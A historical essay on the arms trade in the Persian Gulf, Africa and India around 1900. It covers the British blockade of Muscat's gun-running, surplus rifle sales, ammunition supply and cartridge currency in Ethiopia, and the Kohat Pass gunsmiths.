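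In May 1909 the British delegate, Sir Arthur Hardinge, described how this refusal would affect the other governments, in a despatch included in the India Office's *Foreign Department Notes. Arms Traffic in the Persian Gulf* (1909). His Italian colleague expected that Germany would be happy to oblige France at Britain's expense. The smaller states had no objection to the British proposals, but would see no reason to accept "obligations which are not accepted by all the Powers". Besides selling to the embargo's customers, the holdout gave governments with no stake in the Gulf a reason not to join. Hardinge also saw an advantage in failure, because a weakened treaty would have restricted Britain, while without one it could still come to an arrangement with the sultan.

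Britain and France also failed to agree on how much land France should get for giving up its rights at Muscat, an open port in Arabia. The Government of India offered 138 square miles around Pondicherry, the main French settlement in India. The land had 195,000 people, and in return France would give up its other Indian settlements as well as its rights at Muscat. Lord Morley, the secretary of state for India, viewed handing British subjects to France "with extreme distaste". The French suggested that Britain might cede the Gambia, its colony in West Africa.

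### The blockade

Britain began a naval blockade of the Makran coast around the end of 1909. In the first season, the navy captured about half of the 20,000 rifles that Afghans had bought, according to a press account in Papers Past. A minister told Parliament that the value of arms imported into Muscat fell from £237,644 in 1908–09 to £103,862 in 1909–10 (Hansard). Officials at the Khyber reported that the Gulf trade had practically stopped in 1911, when the price of a Martini-Metford there rose from 250 to 350 rupees.

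The blockade was also expensive and clumsy. By October 1911 it had cost over £327,000, more than the value of all the arms Muscat imported in its busiest year. The Admiralty and the Government of India argued over who should pay. When the Admiralty asked for prize money for the captured rifles, India valued them as scrap at about three rupees each. The Admiralty replied that if the rifles were so poor, it could not see why anyone was trying so hard to stop them. Crews threw captured arms overboard until they found that local divers were bringing them up. Rifles they handed to the sultan often went back on the market.

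Britain landed troops in Makran in 1910 and 1911, and in March 1911 soldiers killed two Baluch men they had mistaken for Afghan smugglers. In December 1910 HMS *Hyacinth* landed men at Dubai after complaints of smuggling. *Time Frame*, a newspaper article in The National, calls the operation disastrous. Smugglers meanwhile found another route through Qatar, then under Ottoman control, and across to the Persian coast further west, according to the India Office's *Muscat* (1928).

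The blockade made smuggling riskier but did not remove the incentive, because the owner of a rifle that got through made more money than before. In January 1913 boatmen were asking 30 rupees to carry a rifle across, up from about one rupee in 1908. But if the frontier price was still near its 1911 level, a rifle that cost about 90 rupees to buy and deliver would have sold for 350.

### The warehouse of 1912 and the French claim

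After two more years of fruitless talks with France, Britain decided to go ahead without it. The sultan, Faisal bin Turki, was open to an arrangement because rebellious tribes in the interior of Oman were arming themselves through his port. But he also needed the income from the trade. At its peak in 1907–08, the duty on arms brought him £16,740, and in 1911–12 his debts gave the dealers so much power over him that he secretly took part in their trade.

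In May 1912 Faisal agreed to open a bonded warehouse that would hold all imported arms until he approved their release. The superintendent would issue licences, each countersigned by the sultan, to individual buyers with an acceptable purpose but not to traders. In effect, this applied Article IX of the Brussels Act to Arabia, but because it did not ban imports, Britain could argue that the French treaty still stood. The official reason for the warehouse was public safety, though Muscat's merchants pointed out that it occupied the ground floor of a house where a large family lived.

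According to the India Office's *Historical Summary of Events in Territories of the Ottoman Empire, Persia* (1928), Britain paid the sultan 100,000 rupees at once and promised the same sum every year. At 15 rupees to the pound, that was about £6,700 a year. A 6 per cent duty on the 1909–10 imports would have come to about £6,200. The blockade had cut the sultan's income from the trade, so Britain could replace what remained for well under half of what he had earned at the peak.

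The rules took effect on 1 September 1912. France said it would accept them only if Britain compensated the French merchants. Britain at first refused, because British, German and Belgian dealers could then demand the same, and offered arbitration instead. In November the Press Association repeated a *Daily Mail* report that France had sent a cruiser to put pressure on the sultan. French dealers tried to avoid the warehouse by moving cargoes from ship to ship, according to the British Library's description of the file *Arms traffic*.

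Early in 1914 Britain paid the French firms £64,495 but gave British dealers nothing. On 4 February France agreed not to invoke its treaty of 1844 against the arms regulations, and left the rest of the treaty in force. Britain bought the French firms' entire stock and gave some of the rifles to friendly rulers, including Sheikh Khazal of Muhammarah in south-western Persia, although the embargo was meant to keep modern rifles from local rulers.

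### What ended the trade

In 1918 the India Office gave the blockade most of the credit, arguing that it had nearly killed the traffic and so brought France to terms. The department had spent a great deal on the blockade and so had reason to judge it favourably. But in February 1911 its own officials had reported a marked rise in shipments to Muscat and thought that Britain could stop the trade at a bearable cost only at the port. They feared that dealers would flood the market with rifles if they heard that Britain might pay compensation. By then the Government of India was advising that buying up the stocks would be cheaper than continuing the blockade.

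The warehouse probably did more than the blockade. It worked from the start, seventeen months before France accepted it, and in 1921 and 1925 British officials reported that Muscat no longer took part in the arms trade, apart from one stretch of coast that the sultan did not control. The blockade helped by making the sultan and the dealers cheaper to buy out. In 1912 Britain was prepared to act on its own reading of the French treaty and settle the quarrel afterwards, which it had avoided doing since the 1890s.

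The blockade up to October 1911 and the payment to the French firms together cost about £391,000, not counting the sultan's subsidy or nearly three more years of patrols. As the Gulf supply dried up, buyers on the frontier also turned to other sources, and thefts of rifles from army depots in India rose sharply.

### French policy or French merchants?

British officials mostly blamed merchants. They thought that Goguyer, who died in October 1909, had powerful supporters who made it hard for his government to interfere, and that the French firms had influence in the Chamber of Deputies. One official in India wrote in July 1909 that there had never been a real chance of agreement because Belgians controlled most of the trade and "Belgian financiers rule at Paris". All this comes from British officials, who had failed to win a concession and so had reason to think badly of French motives. Hardinge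 was already calling those motives petty and sordid.

Policy also played some part. French diplomats were defending a treaty right that they could exchange for something else, and the Gambia was a lot to ask for on behalf of a few shopkeepers. But there is no sign that France wanted the frontier tribes armed, whereas it had wanted Menelik armed against Italy. By 1908 France was Britain's partner in the Entente, and a war on the Indian frontier would have tied down British troops that France might need in Europe.

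The settlement supports the view that France did not mean to weaken British India, because France gave up the right for £64,495, paid to a few merchant firms, and gained no territory. The growing danger from Germany may also have made France more willing to settle. Britain had more difficulty at Djibouti, where the French administration itself profited from the trade, and the powers needed further agreements on arms for Ethiopia in 1906 and 1930.

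## Surplus rifles and the quality gap

Many of the rifles that Afghans bought at Muscat in 1908 were single-shot Martinis, at a time when every European army had repeaters. Most buyers faced a similar quality gap between the arms they could obtain and those the supplying armies then used. Competition among suppliers gave rulers somewhere to buy weapons, but rarely the newest ones, because European armies took those first and merchants dealt mainly in surplus arms that armies had replaced and sold off.

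Surplus arms were very cheap. Dunn's *Remington "Rolling Blocks" in the Horn of Africa* cites an 1877 catalogue in which Remington asked $17, or about £3 10s, for a new rifle of the type it had sold to Egypt. In 1905 the Australian government accepted 4s 6d each for old Martini-Henrys. A dealer could buy fifteen of these for the 1877 price of one new Remington.

### How far behind

When an army adopted a better rifle, it first passed the old ones down to its second-line troops, and dealers got what was left. In February 1881, ten years after Britain adopted the Martini-Henry and seven after it began to issue the rifle widely, the war secretary told the Commons that the militia would get it gradually, once the stock of Sniders ran out (Hansard). Irish militiamen were still training with what one member of Parliament called "the obsolete Snider" in 1887 (Hansard), and nearly half of Britain's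 Indian troops still carried Sniders in June 1891 (Hansard).

In the table, each rifle's lag starts in the year the army that had used it chose a replacement. For the papal army's rifles, it starts in the year that army ceased to exist.

| Rifle and army | Adopted | Replaced | Sold or supplied on | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enfield muzzle-loader, Britain | 1853 | 1866 | 1878, public sales | 12 |
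| Snider, Britain | 1866 | 1871 | about 1891, to the East Africa Company | 20 |
| Remington, papal army | by 1870 | 1870 | 1881, to Menelik | 11 |
| Gras, France | 1874 | 1886 | 1895, to Menelik | 9 |
| Berdan, Russia | 1870 | 1891 | 1895, to Menelik | 4 |
| Martini-Henry, Britain | 1871 | 1888 | 1902, by auction in Sydney | 14 |
| Model 1888, Germany | 1888 | 1898 | after 1903, to Menelik | at least 5 |

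The median lag is eleven years. Britain adopted a new main infantry rifle in 1866, 1871 and 1888, so a buyer eleven years behind was usually one model behind and sometimes two.

Some of these dates are firmer than others. The Remingtons came from a Belgian order for the Pope's army, which the Italians took over when they captured Rome in 1870. Their cartridge did not suit the Italian army. Dunn says Antonelli agreed in 1881 to send Menelik 5,000 of the rifles, though Darkwah found a contract for only 2,000. The Gras and Berdan rows use 1895, when French and Russian rifles came through Djibouti. Forgotten Weapons dates French and Russian support to the 1880s as well, and any earlier delivery would shorten the lag. Another Forgotten Weapons article includes two German rifles with Menelik's mark among the arms used to defeat Italy in 1896. But a reader pointed out that both are stamped to show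 the Germans had altered them for a pointed bullet introduced in about 1903, so they probably reached Ethiopia well after Adwa.

France and Russia, which wanted Menelik to be able to resist Italy, had the two shortest lags with firm upper limits. This suggests that rivalry between states could shorten the delay, although it did not remove it. The evidence is weak, since Italy also had political reasons for its sales and its lag was eleven years.

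A ruler could avoid the delay by capturing weapons. Most Egyptian soldiers did not have Remingtons until 1875. Emperor Yohannes took almost 20,000 of the rifles, according to Dunn, when he defeated two Egyptian armies in 1875 and 1876, so his men had them almost as soon as the Egyptians did. The Mahdists of Sudan captured nearly 10,000 more in 1883 and another 15,000 when Khartoum fell in 1885.

A state with money and a port could also order new rifles, as Siam did from Japan in 1902. Ismail, the ruler of Egypt, contracted for 60,000 Remingtons in June 1869, while European armies were still keeping nearly all of their best breechloaders. But when France went to war with Prussia in 1870, it took everything Remington could make. Ismail agreed to wait, hoping to gain influence in Paris, and France received some of the rifles he had ordered. He fell behind on his payments to Remington from 1876,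 and Britain occupied Egypt in 1882.

### Policy or leftovers?

Governments may have sold old rifles deliberately, to keep their customers weaker than their own troops. Or the delay may have been an unplanned result of the way armies re-equipped. The Brussels Act was certainly deliberate, since it allowed dealers to sell Africans only flintlocks. Dunn describes a similarly deliberate policy in Sudan after 1898, when the British kept first-rate weapons for their regulars and issued old Remingtons to local police and militia. But these men were British subjects, whereas an independent ruler could look for another seller.

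British India's gift of arms to the Afghan emir Sher Ali in 1870 is harder to classify. In August the emir sent an agent to Peshawar to buy 1,200 infantry rifles with three grooves in the barrel, 1,200 three-grooved carbines for his cavalry, 1,000 pairs of pistols and ten million percussion caps. The Government of India decided to give him arms instead of selling them. According to Qatar Digital Library's *Rebellion of Mohammad Yaqub Khan*, the government authorised 1,200 two-grooved Brunswick rifles, a design of the 1830s, together with 1,200 three-grooved carbines, 3,000 smooth-bore pistols and one million caps.

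The emir got worse rifles than he had asked for, but the carbines were the kind he wanted. Officials had first checked "what arms could be spared" from the Peshawar arsenal, which suggests they were clearing stock. But they could also have used the stock as an excuse for sending poor rifles, and they would naturally have given up the worst arms first. The emir was asking for muzzle-loaders four years after Britain had adopted the breech-loading Snider, so he would have been behind even if he had received everything on his list. He had also privately paid workmen in Peshawar 10,000 rupees to make a thousand cavalry carbines, many of which burst when his men fired them.

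British ministers came to think even old rifles were too dangerous to sell. In 1879 a member of Parliament complained that buyers were getting government rifles for a few shillings and shipping them to Africa. Lord Eustace Cecil replied for the War Office that it had held two public sales of muzzle-loaders the year before, at about 5s or 6s each, and planned no more (Hansard). In 1881 another minister, Joseph Chamberlain, said the previous government had sold 200,000 Enfields at an average of 1s 6d (Hansard). Both men called the rifles unserviceable and some of them unsafe.

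In early 1891 Lord Salisbury objected that selling disused arms had done very great mischief, especially in Africa, and the War Office decided to break up its old Sniders. Its financial secretary explained this to the Commons in April 1893, according to Hansard. The decision is evidence that the government did not want African rulers to have slightly outdated rifles. But the War Office still supplied the colonies and chartered companies, which governed territory under royal charter. An opposition member pointed out that it had sold some new Sniders to the East Africa Company about eighteen months earlier, and that it had expected Snider sales to increase the £105,000 it was raising from old stores.

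The colonies also had surplus weapons. According to *New Zealand Arms to Afghanistan*, three officers met in early 1907 to decide what to do with New Zealand's obsolete weapons. The store held 17,469 firearms, including 11,320 Sniders and 5,206 Martini-Henrys. It also held 840 Remington-Lees, American repeaters that the government had imported in 1887 and withdrawn a year later because the ammunition was poor. The officers considered dumping everything at sea, but expected the newspapers to call it a waste.

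They sold the weapons by tender instead, on condition that the buyer exported them only to Great Britain. A Manchester firm bought the lot, with the usable ammunition and 600 swords, for about £6,000, or less than 7s a gun. Captain James O'Sullivan, the director of military stores, recorded the serial number of every weapon and sent the details to the War Office in London, which wrote back four months later to ask why he had sent them.

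In May 1909 the *Englishman*, a Calcutta newspaper, reported that smugglers had taken rifles with Australian and New Zealand markings to the tribes on India's north-west frontier. The condition of sale had not restricted what British dealers did with the rifles after they landed. That month the war secretary, Richard Haldane, told the Commons that both governments would prevent such sales in future, according to Hansard.

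Australia had been more careful, as Military History and Heritage Victoria's *Disposal of obsolete Australian military firearms in 1905* shows. A Sydney dealer offered 5s each for 4,731 Martini-Henrys, but the government accepted 4s 6d from the English gunmaker W. W. Greener because it would take the whole stock. Officials also expected Greener to turn the rifles into sporting guns, keeping them out of the South Sea islands. Greener bought 13,425 and denied that any had gone to the frontier. Investigators traced the Australian rifles found there to a 1902 Sydney auction, where second-hand dealers had bought them.

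Officials in New Zealand and Australia tried to control where the rifles went, but the rifles still reached the frontier because dealers had so much to gain. A Martini-Metford, admittedly a better rifle, sold at the Khyber Pass in about 1908 for 250 rupees, or nearly £17.

The trade at Djibouti also looks like an ordinary market. In the early 1900s a visitor to three arms shops there noted their prices, which are in the British file *Arms traffic*. A Mauser with 100 cartridges cost 30 to 50 dollars, a Martini-Henry 25 to 40 and a Gras 14½. Some of the Mausers were magazine rifles. A modern weapon cost two to three times as much as an old one, so for many buyers the quality gap was partly a matter of money.

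Governments sometimes used surplus rifles as a tool of policy, generally to arm an ally cheaply. Italy did this with its papal Remingtons, and the Ottoman government gave old Sniders and Martinis to friendly tribes in Arabia as it bought newer rifles for its own army.

### Flintlocks from Liège

Some buyers preferred older designs. The cheapest firearms sold in Africa were "trade guns", smooth-bore muzzle-loaders that European workshops made mainly for African customers. In the 1860s John Goodman, a Birmingham gunmaker, complained that his African customers rejected every improvement and wanted the flintlocks their grandfathers had used.

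Around the mouth of the Congo, buyers had practical reasons to prefer flintlock muskets. A percussion gun was useless without caps, which were often scarce, while flints were easy to find. Local smiths could repair a soft iron barrel. A wide smooth bore could also take coarse powder and fire scraps of iron or copper, or even stones. People also fired guns at funerals, where a loud musket was better than an accurate rifle.

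In 1868 a trading company from Le Havre bought about 600,000 old flintlocks from the French state. When the government asked for them back in the summer of 1870 to fight Prussia, the company had only 330,000 left in France and had sent most of the others to Africa. A few years later, France sold off its percussion muskets. Dealers in Liège, the centre of Belgian gunmaking, bought them and converted them into flintlocks, an older type, because African customers would pay for them. Between 1884 and 1888 one Dutch company brought about 24,000 guns a year into the Congo estuary, most of them converted in this way.

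Liège also made new trade guns. Families did much of the work at home, and in the late 1850s Liège gunmakers earned 12 to 17 shillings a week, while those in Birmingham earned at least 30. In 1896 nearly 9,000 people in the Liège trade still worked at home, and demand from Africa helped keep this old industry alive.

Rulers who wanted to fight European armies wanted different guns. Rimbaud wrote in *Voyage en Abyssinie et au Harrar* in August 1887 that he had taken Menelik a few thousand percussion guns, although Darkwah counted only 800. According to an editor's note to a letter from Menelik, the king accepted these old guns reluctantly and put off paying for them.

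*Firearms in the East African Hinterland and Their Impact on the Military* (Pawełczak 2025) cites a report that some muskets in East Africa fell apart after four or five shots. A Hamburg firm's agent reported that its muskets had killed thirty people in Kilwa, presumably their users. From the 1870s, older breechloaders from Europe also reached the region. A good musket cost 3¼ to 4¼ thalers on the coast in the 1840s, but by the 1880s a Winchester repeater, probably second-hand, could cost as little as 2. East African buyers still lagged behind Europe, but they could now get a much better gun for less money.

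### Machine guns and artillery

Armies produced no comparable surplus of machine guns. Britain ordered its first Maxims in 1888, and European armies were still using guns of that type in 1914. A ruler who wanted one had to buy it new or receive it as a gift. Ethiopian regional lords had some machine guns by about 1900, up to twelve years after the British order, and Siam got some from Japan in 1906, eighteen years after it. No source mentions Samori having any by the time the French captured him in 1898.

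The first modern field guns took about as long to arrive. The British army adopted William Armstrong's breech-loading gun in 1859. In March 1870 Sher Ali sent two blacksmiths to Peshawar to learn how to make one. A year later, twelve years after the British adopted the gun, Kabul's gunmakers had several copies ready for trial. Smoke leaked from the breech at first. After repairs, three of the guns fired their shells a long way without leaking, according to Qatar Digital Library.

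The quality gap was also wider in heavy weapons than in rifles. A soldier with a muzzle-loading Enfield fired about a third as fast as one with a Snider, but a single Maxim could match sixty men with Sniders. The French field gun of the 1890s fired up to twenty-two times as fast as its predecessors. European armies that adopted quick-firing guns had old field guns to dispose of, but an old field gun was a much poorer substitute for a new one than an old rifle was.

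Rich buyers could get more modern weapons. In the 1870s Egypt bought Gatling guns through Remington, at about the time the Royal Navy adopted them. Siam's new Armstrong guns at Paknam were also modern, but their crews hardly knew how to use them.

The quality gap in rifles narrowed after 1900. Weapons and Warfare notes that the magazine rifle then stayed in front-line service for half a century. Once European armies stopped changing rifles every ten years or so, buyers could catch up. The unused 1914-pattern rifles that Afghanistan bought from Britain in 1936 were a 22-year-old design, but they were not much worse than what British infantry carried. By then the gap was wider in other weapons, such as the aircraft and gas that Italy used in Ethiopia in 1935–36.

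### When the gap mattered in battle

The largest advance in infantry weapons was from the muzzle-loader to the breechloader. On 10 April 1868 British soldiers with new Snider breechloaders met a charge by the army of the Ethiopian emperor Tewodros. Many of the Ethiopians had only smooth-bore muskets, and Caulk judges that the breechloaders were decisive.

Even with this gap, the better-armed side sometimes lost. Yohannes's men had mostly spears and muskets when they defeated Egyptian troops with breechloaders in 1875 and 1876. The Egyptians had hardly practised shooting. Dunn mentions one section that hit a target fifty yards away with only five of 190 rounds. General Charles Gordon, who commanded Egyptian troops in Sudan, estimated that they used 3,000 rounds for every enemy they hit. In 1893 Siamese troops with Mannlicher repeaters lost to a smaller force that mostly carried the single-shot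 Gras, again largely because of poor training.

An older breechloader did nearly as well as a newer one when its users had numbers or cover. At Dogali in 1887, Ethiopians with Remingtons destroyed an Italian column that they greatly outnumbered. According to Gordon, a Remington bullet could kill at 2,000 yards, much further than most soldiers could aim, so the rifle's age hardly mattered. Colonial troops often had old rifles themselves. An Indian regiment with Sniders in 1891 would have had a poorer weapon than any frontier tribesman who had bought a Martini-Henry. Even a trade gun could be dangerous at close range. In 1868, men hidden in thick bush beside a creek near the Congo wounded six of a British landing party, who could see nobody to shoot at.

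Newer weapons mattered most against men who had to cross open ground or defend a fixed position. Samori's soldiers fought hard with good rifles in 1892, but they had no artillery and lost about ten men for every French casualty. At Omdurman, in September 1898, the Mahdists attacked across an open plain towards magazine rifles, machine guns and artillery. Most of the attackers carried swords and spears, although Dunn treats the battle as the defeat of the Remington. Many of the captured rifles had lost their sights, because Sudanese owners thought sights made a gun shoot high. The Mahdists would probably have lost even with new Martini-Henrys.

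It is hard to tell how much smokeless powder contributed to such victories, because armies that had it usually also had machine guns and modern shells. But smokeless powder certainly helped hidden riflemen, and most buyers still had black-powder cartridges.

Old rifles remained in use for decades. Ethiopians still had thousands of Remingtons when Italy invaded in 1935, 66 years after the Egyptian contract. In 1916 Ali Dinar, the sultan of Darfur in western Sudan, gave Remingtons to a thousand picked men for his war against Britain. The men forced down a British aeroplane and wounded its pilot, but Ali Dinar lost the war.

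## Cartridges, spare parts and repair

A Remington from the Egyptian contract of 1869 could still fire in 1935, but only with cartridges that fitted it. A ruler who bought breechloaders had to keep buying or making ammunition for as long as he meant to use them. If his suppliers stopped selling cartridges, his army could be left with rifles it could not fire.

Muskets created less dependence on foreign suppliers because local smiths could copy and repair them. Some smiths could also cast artillery. *Firearms in the Central Sudan* (Smaldone, 1972) reports that workshops in Zinder, in what is now Niger, made perhaps forty cannon. Smiths in neighbouring Bornu probably learned to cast cannon by copying two guns that the ruler of Zinder had sent.

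### Making a cartridge

A flintlock musket needs only loose black powder, a lead ball and a flint. According to Legassick's *Firearms, Horses and Samorian army Organization 1870–1898*, powder makers in the region where Samori fought mixed seven parts saltpetre with two of charcoal and one of sulphur, which is close to a European recipe of 7 to 1.5 to 1. They imported the sulphur and found the rest locally. Anybody who could melt lead could cast a ball, and the gun would fire even if the ball fitted loosely.

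A breechloader's brass case is hard to make. It has to slide into the chamber, swell under the pressure of the shot to stop gas escaping backwards, and then shrink enough for the shooter to pull it out. A factory punches a disc from sheet brass, presses it into a cup and forces the cup through a series of narrower dies, heating the metal between steps to prevent cracking. A village smith had neither the presses nor brass of even thickness. Samori's smiths made some cases from imported copper, but a weak case could burst. Even factory cases could fail with age or poor care. According to Dunn, the base of a cartridge blew off when General Gordon was using a Remington during the siege of Khartoum.

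The primer is a small cap in the base of the cartridge that explodes when the firing pin hits it. The usual explosive was mercury fulminate, which chemists made from mercury, nitric acid and alcohol in a risky process. A smith could not make it from local materials.

A man could cast the bullet himself, but it had to fit the barrel closely. *Ethiopian military rifle cartridges*, a collectors' article, describes two German cartridges with the same 57-millimetre case. The first had a bullet .318 inch across, and its 1903 successor had one .323 inch across. Firing the newer cartridge in an older rifle could force an oversized bullet down the barrel at dangerous pressure.

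Refilling a fired case was much easier than making one. A smith could knock out the old primer, press in a new one, pour in black powder and add a bullet. He still needed primers, and the brass wore out after repeated use.

A ruler without a chemical industry could not make smokeless powder. Makers treat cotton with nitric and sulphuric acids, wash it thoroughly, soften it with solvents and shape it into grains. Badly washed powder can catch fire in storage. Black powder was a poor substitute because it quickly fouled the narrow barrels of the newer rifles. A ruler with no reliable supplier might therefore have done better with an old black-powder Gras or Remington than with a Lebel, although the Lebel was the better weapon.

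Spare parts raised similar problems. A smith could make a wooden stock, but springs, firing pins and bolts needed good steel and an exact fit. Augustus Wylde, who visited the Ethiopian town of Adwa in 1883, thought local repairs were "of the roughest description", according to Dunn. Yet these repairs kept many Remingtons working because the design was simple and very strong. Ethiopian armourers later managed harder jobs. McCollum's *Ethiopia*, a set of short articles on rifles exported from the country, describes French Berthier repeaters that they had altered to work without the metal clips that normally held the cartridges in the magazine. One armourer had adapted a German single-shot carbine of 1871 to fire a small-bore smokeless cartridge, presumably because that ammunition was easier to get.

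### The ammunition for one battle

An army with 50,000 rifles and 100 cartridges for each has five million cartridges. These figures are realistic, since Bulatovich put Menelik's own regular troops at about 60,000 in 1897, and an Egyptian infantryman carried 100 cartridges. If each man fires half of his cartridges in one battle, the army uses 2.5 million. At the rate Dunn gives for troops firing at close range, 15 to 20 shots a minute, a man would fire those 50 cartridges in about three minutes.

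The table shows how long three workshops would have needed to replace them, using Dunn's figures for Cairo and Khartoum and Wheeler's for the emir's arsenal at Kabul.

| Workshop | Output | Days to replace 2.5 million | Days to replace 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cairo, 1882 | up to 60,000 a day | 42 | 83 |
| Khartoum, 1884–85 | 40,000–50,000 a week | 350–438 | 700–875 |
| Kabul, 1893 | 3,000 a day | 833 | 1,667 |

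At 300 working days a year, Kabul would have needed nearly three years to replace the cartridges used in one battle. Cairo could have done it in six weeks, but its factory was the largest of four that the Egyptian ruler Ismail set up with machinery bought through Remington. It had 2,000 workers on shifts around the clock, and they still averaged only about 30 cartridges each a day. Despite this supply, Britain defeated Egypt's army in September 1882.

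Remington's cartridge held 76 grains of powder and a 400-grain bullet, so the 2.5 million cartridges would have used about 12 tonnes of powder and 65 tonnes of lead, plus the brass. At Gordon's rate of one hit per 3,000 rounds, the soldiers would have hit about 830 people. Better training would have saved ammunition, but target practice uses cartridges, and an army short of them had reason to skip it.

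Rulers who bought through merchants and agents often started with far fewer cartridges than a long war required. Antonelli's delivery to Menelik in January 1889 had 47 cartridges for each rifle, and the cargo that Soleillet brought to Aden in 1886 had about 140. The Friday Times' *Gunrunning to the Northwest Frontier and the Crash of 1910* estimates that smugglers took 30,000 rifles and three million rounds a year across the Gulf, or 100 rounds a rifle. Governments that could openly order from abroad bought many more. Siam's Japanese order of 1902 had nearly 950 cartridges for each rifle, and the Afghan consignment of about 1931 had 1,000. An army with 1,000 rounds a rifle could fight twenty battles like the one in the example, while Antonelli's 4,700 Remingtons would have run out of cartridges during the first.

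### Ethiopia's many calibres

Menelik had an extra difficulty because he had bought from so many sellers. The army that fought at Adwa used at least nine kinds of cartridge, so a soldier who ran out could not count on getting more from the man beside him. Weapons and Warfare lists the Snider, Martini-Henry, Chassepot, Gras and a few Lebels, but the army also had the Vetterli, the Berdan and two types of Remington. The Remingtons that Yohannes had captured from Egypt were about 11 millimetres in bore, while Italy's papal Remingtons took a 12.7-millimetre round. The Gras and the Chassepot were also about 11 millimetres, but the Gras used a brass cartridge and the Chassepot a paper one.

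Later purchases made Ethiopia's mix of cartridges worse. According to *Ethiopian military rifle cartridges*, the country added old Dutch Beaumonts and German rifles after Adwa, then Austrian, British and newer German rifles from First World War surplus. These required five more types of cartridge. Colonel Powell, who travelled there in the 1920s, wrote that "every conceivable make and model and calibre" was available.

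Using a mixture of rifles had one advantage, since no single supplier could disarm the whole army by stopping its ammunition. When Italy broke with Menelik, he could still get cartridges for his Gras rifles from France, but these were useless in the Vetterlis that Italy had supplied. Rivalry between suppliers therefore helped a buyer less with cartridges than with rifles, unless several firms made the same round. Some rounds did have several makers. The British firm Kynoch, for example, made cartridges for Egypt's Remingtons.

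Factory cartridges were expensive in Ethiopia, and people reloaded old cases with poor local powder and sometimes with bullets carved from slate. According to Forgotten Weapons, the Emperor Haile Selassie Ammunition Factory in Addis Ababa opened with Czech technical help in the late 1940s, half a century after Adwa. Jenzen-Jones, in *Ethiopian .30-06, 7.62 × 51 mm & 7.92 × 57 mm cartridges*, thinks the country probably began making ammunition some thirty years before the earliest date he is sure of. Any earlier factory was evidently too small to supply the army without imports.

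### Cartridges as money

Ethiopians also used cartridges as small change for the Maria Theresa thaler. Count Gleichen, who visited Menelik with a British mission, described the system in a passage that the Otago Witness reprinted in *A strange Currency* (1898). Three cartridges bought a bar of salt, and five bars made a thaler. People accepted cartridges of any make, including shotgun cartridges. Some people replaced the powder with dust and put the bullet back. Everyone knew of the fraud, but bad cartridges circulated as easily as good ones, and a soldier might discover in battle that his belt was full of them.

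| Date | Cartridge | Number to a thaler | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1898 | any make, supposedly loaded | 15 | Otago Witness |
| About 1900 | new, still in its paper band | 10 | MoneyMuseum |
| About 1900 | empty | 28–32 | MoneyMuseum |
| 1903 | empty | 16 | Dunn |
| 1920s | used | 6 | MoneyMuseum |
| Late 1920s | loaded, for the Gras | 5 | Yirga |
| By 1937 | loaded, French-made | 10–20 | Yirga |

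MoneyMuseum's *Ethiopia/Yemen, Ammunition Bag with 22 Cartridges* attributes the rise in the value of cartridges in the 1920s to the European arms embargo of 1919. Yirga, in *Cartridges as Coins*, links the later fall to the war with Italy, which flooded Ethiopia with ammunition. The figures come from different places and are not strictly comparable, but an empty case was worth about a third of a new cartridge in 1900 and nearly as much as a loaded one in the 1920s. This suggests that brass had become the scarce part, since people could find powder and lead locally.

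At about 10 cartridges to the thaler, the 2.5 million cartridges in the example would have cost 250,000 thalers. That is more than the minimum of 200,000 thalers a year that Darkwah says Menelik received from his dependent territories before 1889. A bulk buyer would have paid less than this street price, but ammunition was clearly a heavy expense.

In the southern Sudan in the late 1880s, Emin Pasha, who governed the area for Egypt, recorded prices in slaves. Dunn reports that a Remington was worth two girls and a girl five packets of ammunition. At twelve rounds a packet, 120 cartridges were worth as much as the rifle.

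### The rifle-makers of the Kohat Pass

On the north-west frontier of British India, the Adam Khel, a clan of the Afridi Pashtuns, made rifles in the Kohat Pass, south of Peshawar. According to The Friday Times, a Pakistani newspaper, the industry began with scrap from 84,900 old rifles that Indian arsenals broke up between 1893 and 1898. Merchants bought the scrap and smuggled the usable parts to the pass, where the Adam Khel hired armourers who had served in Indian regiments.

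After hard fighting on the frontier in 1897–98, the British investigated where the tribes had got their weapons. They estimated that the tribes had about 48,000 firearms, 7,700 of them modern. Of the modern ones, some 3,000 came from illicitly obtained materials, 2,500 were British gifts to allies and frontier villages, and 1,400 were lost or stolen army weapons.

When the authorities began crushing scrapped rifles under steel hammers, parts became so expensive that the gunsmiths started making whole rifles. The Friday Times dates this to 1897, which is probably a little early because the new controls followed the inquiry. The bolt was the hardest part to make, and thieves particularly wanted British bolts.

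The British thought the copies inferior to the originals. A caption in History of Pashtuns (2019), a blog that reproduces George Rodger's photographs of 1941, describes them as perfect replicas, as accurate as the army's rifles, although they were made from scrap iron without mechanical power. Such captions tend to flatter, but by 1941 the gunsmiths had also had forty more years of practice. Malik (2016), in *Darra Adam Khel*, found that the workshops there had come to specialise, some in barrels and others in breech mechanisms, stocks or ammunition.

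Their customers still depended on cartridges from elsewhere. According to The Friday Times, thieves took three million rounds a year from the British, mostly in transit from the depots to the frontier. This would have been about 390 for each of the 7,700 modern rifles. Traders dug lead out of the banks behind army targets. After a battle, boys searched the ground for empty cases to refill, and the British estimated that their troops had left more than 2.5 million of them. Even in the 1980s, Malik reports, gunsmiths in the area took apart tank shells from the war in Afghanistan for metal to make ammunition.

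The market for rifles from the pass collapsed when imported rifles from Muscat became plentiful. In Tirah, the Afridi highlands, a Martini cost 500 rupees in 1906 but only 130 in 1908. The market recovered only after the naval blockade raised prices again.

### Controls on ammunition

Governments knew that rifles were useless without cartridges. The Brussels Act required both to be stored in state-supervised warehouses. In 1888 Italy distrusted Menelik and withheld cartridges from him, although he already had its rifles.

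In India the army ordered its soldiers to pick up their empty cases during frontier operations. It tightened the rules on storing ammunition, had railway police search luggage, and gave sentries inferior rifles so that nobody would attack them for their weapons. But it left the Kohat workshops alone. The Friday Times explains that the British preferred the tribes to have poor rifles of their own making rather than stolen British ones. Malik adds that the colonial government licensed the gunsmiths, reportedly to keep out better weapons from abroad. The local rifles were also less of a threat if the government could limit the supply of cartridges, although theft on this scale meant that it did so poorly.

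The British were stricter in Sudan after conquering it in 1898. They tried to stop all new supplies of cases, lead, powder and primers, which was easier than searching every village for Remingtons. Between 1924 and 1935 Afghanistan asked Britain for machinery and raw materials to make ammunition. The export licensing section of the Board of Trade took part in the correspondence, which is now in the Qatar Digital Library. In 1935 suppliers refused Ethiopia licences.

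An embargo on rifles does little once a country has plenty, because rifles last for decades. Armies use up their cartridges, so an embargo on those still works. It affects armies that fight large battles more than raiders who fire a few shots a week.

### How long the substitutes lasted

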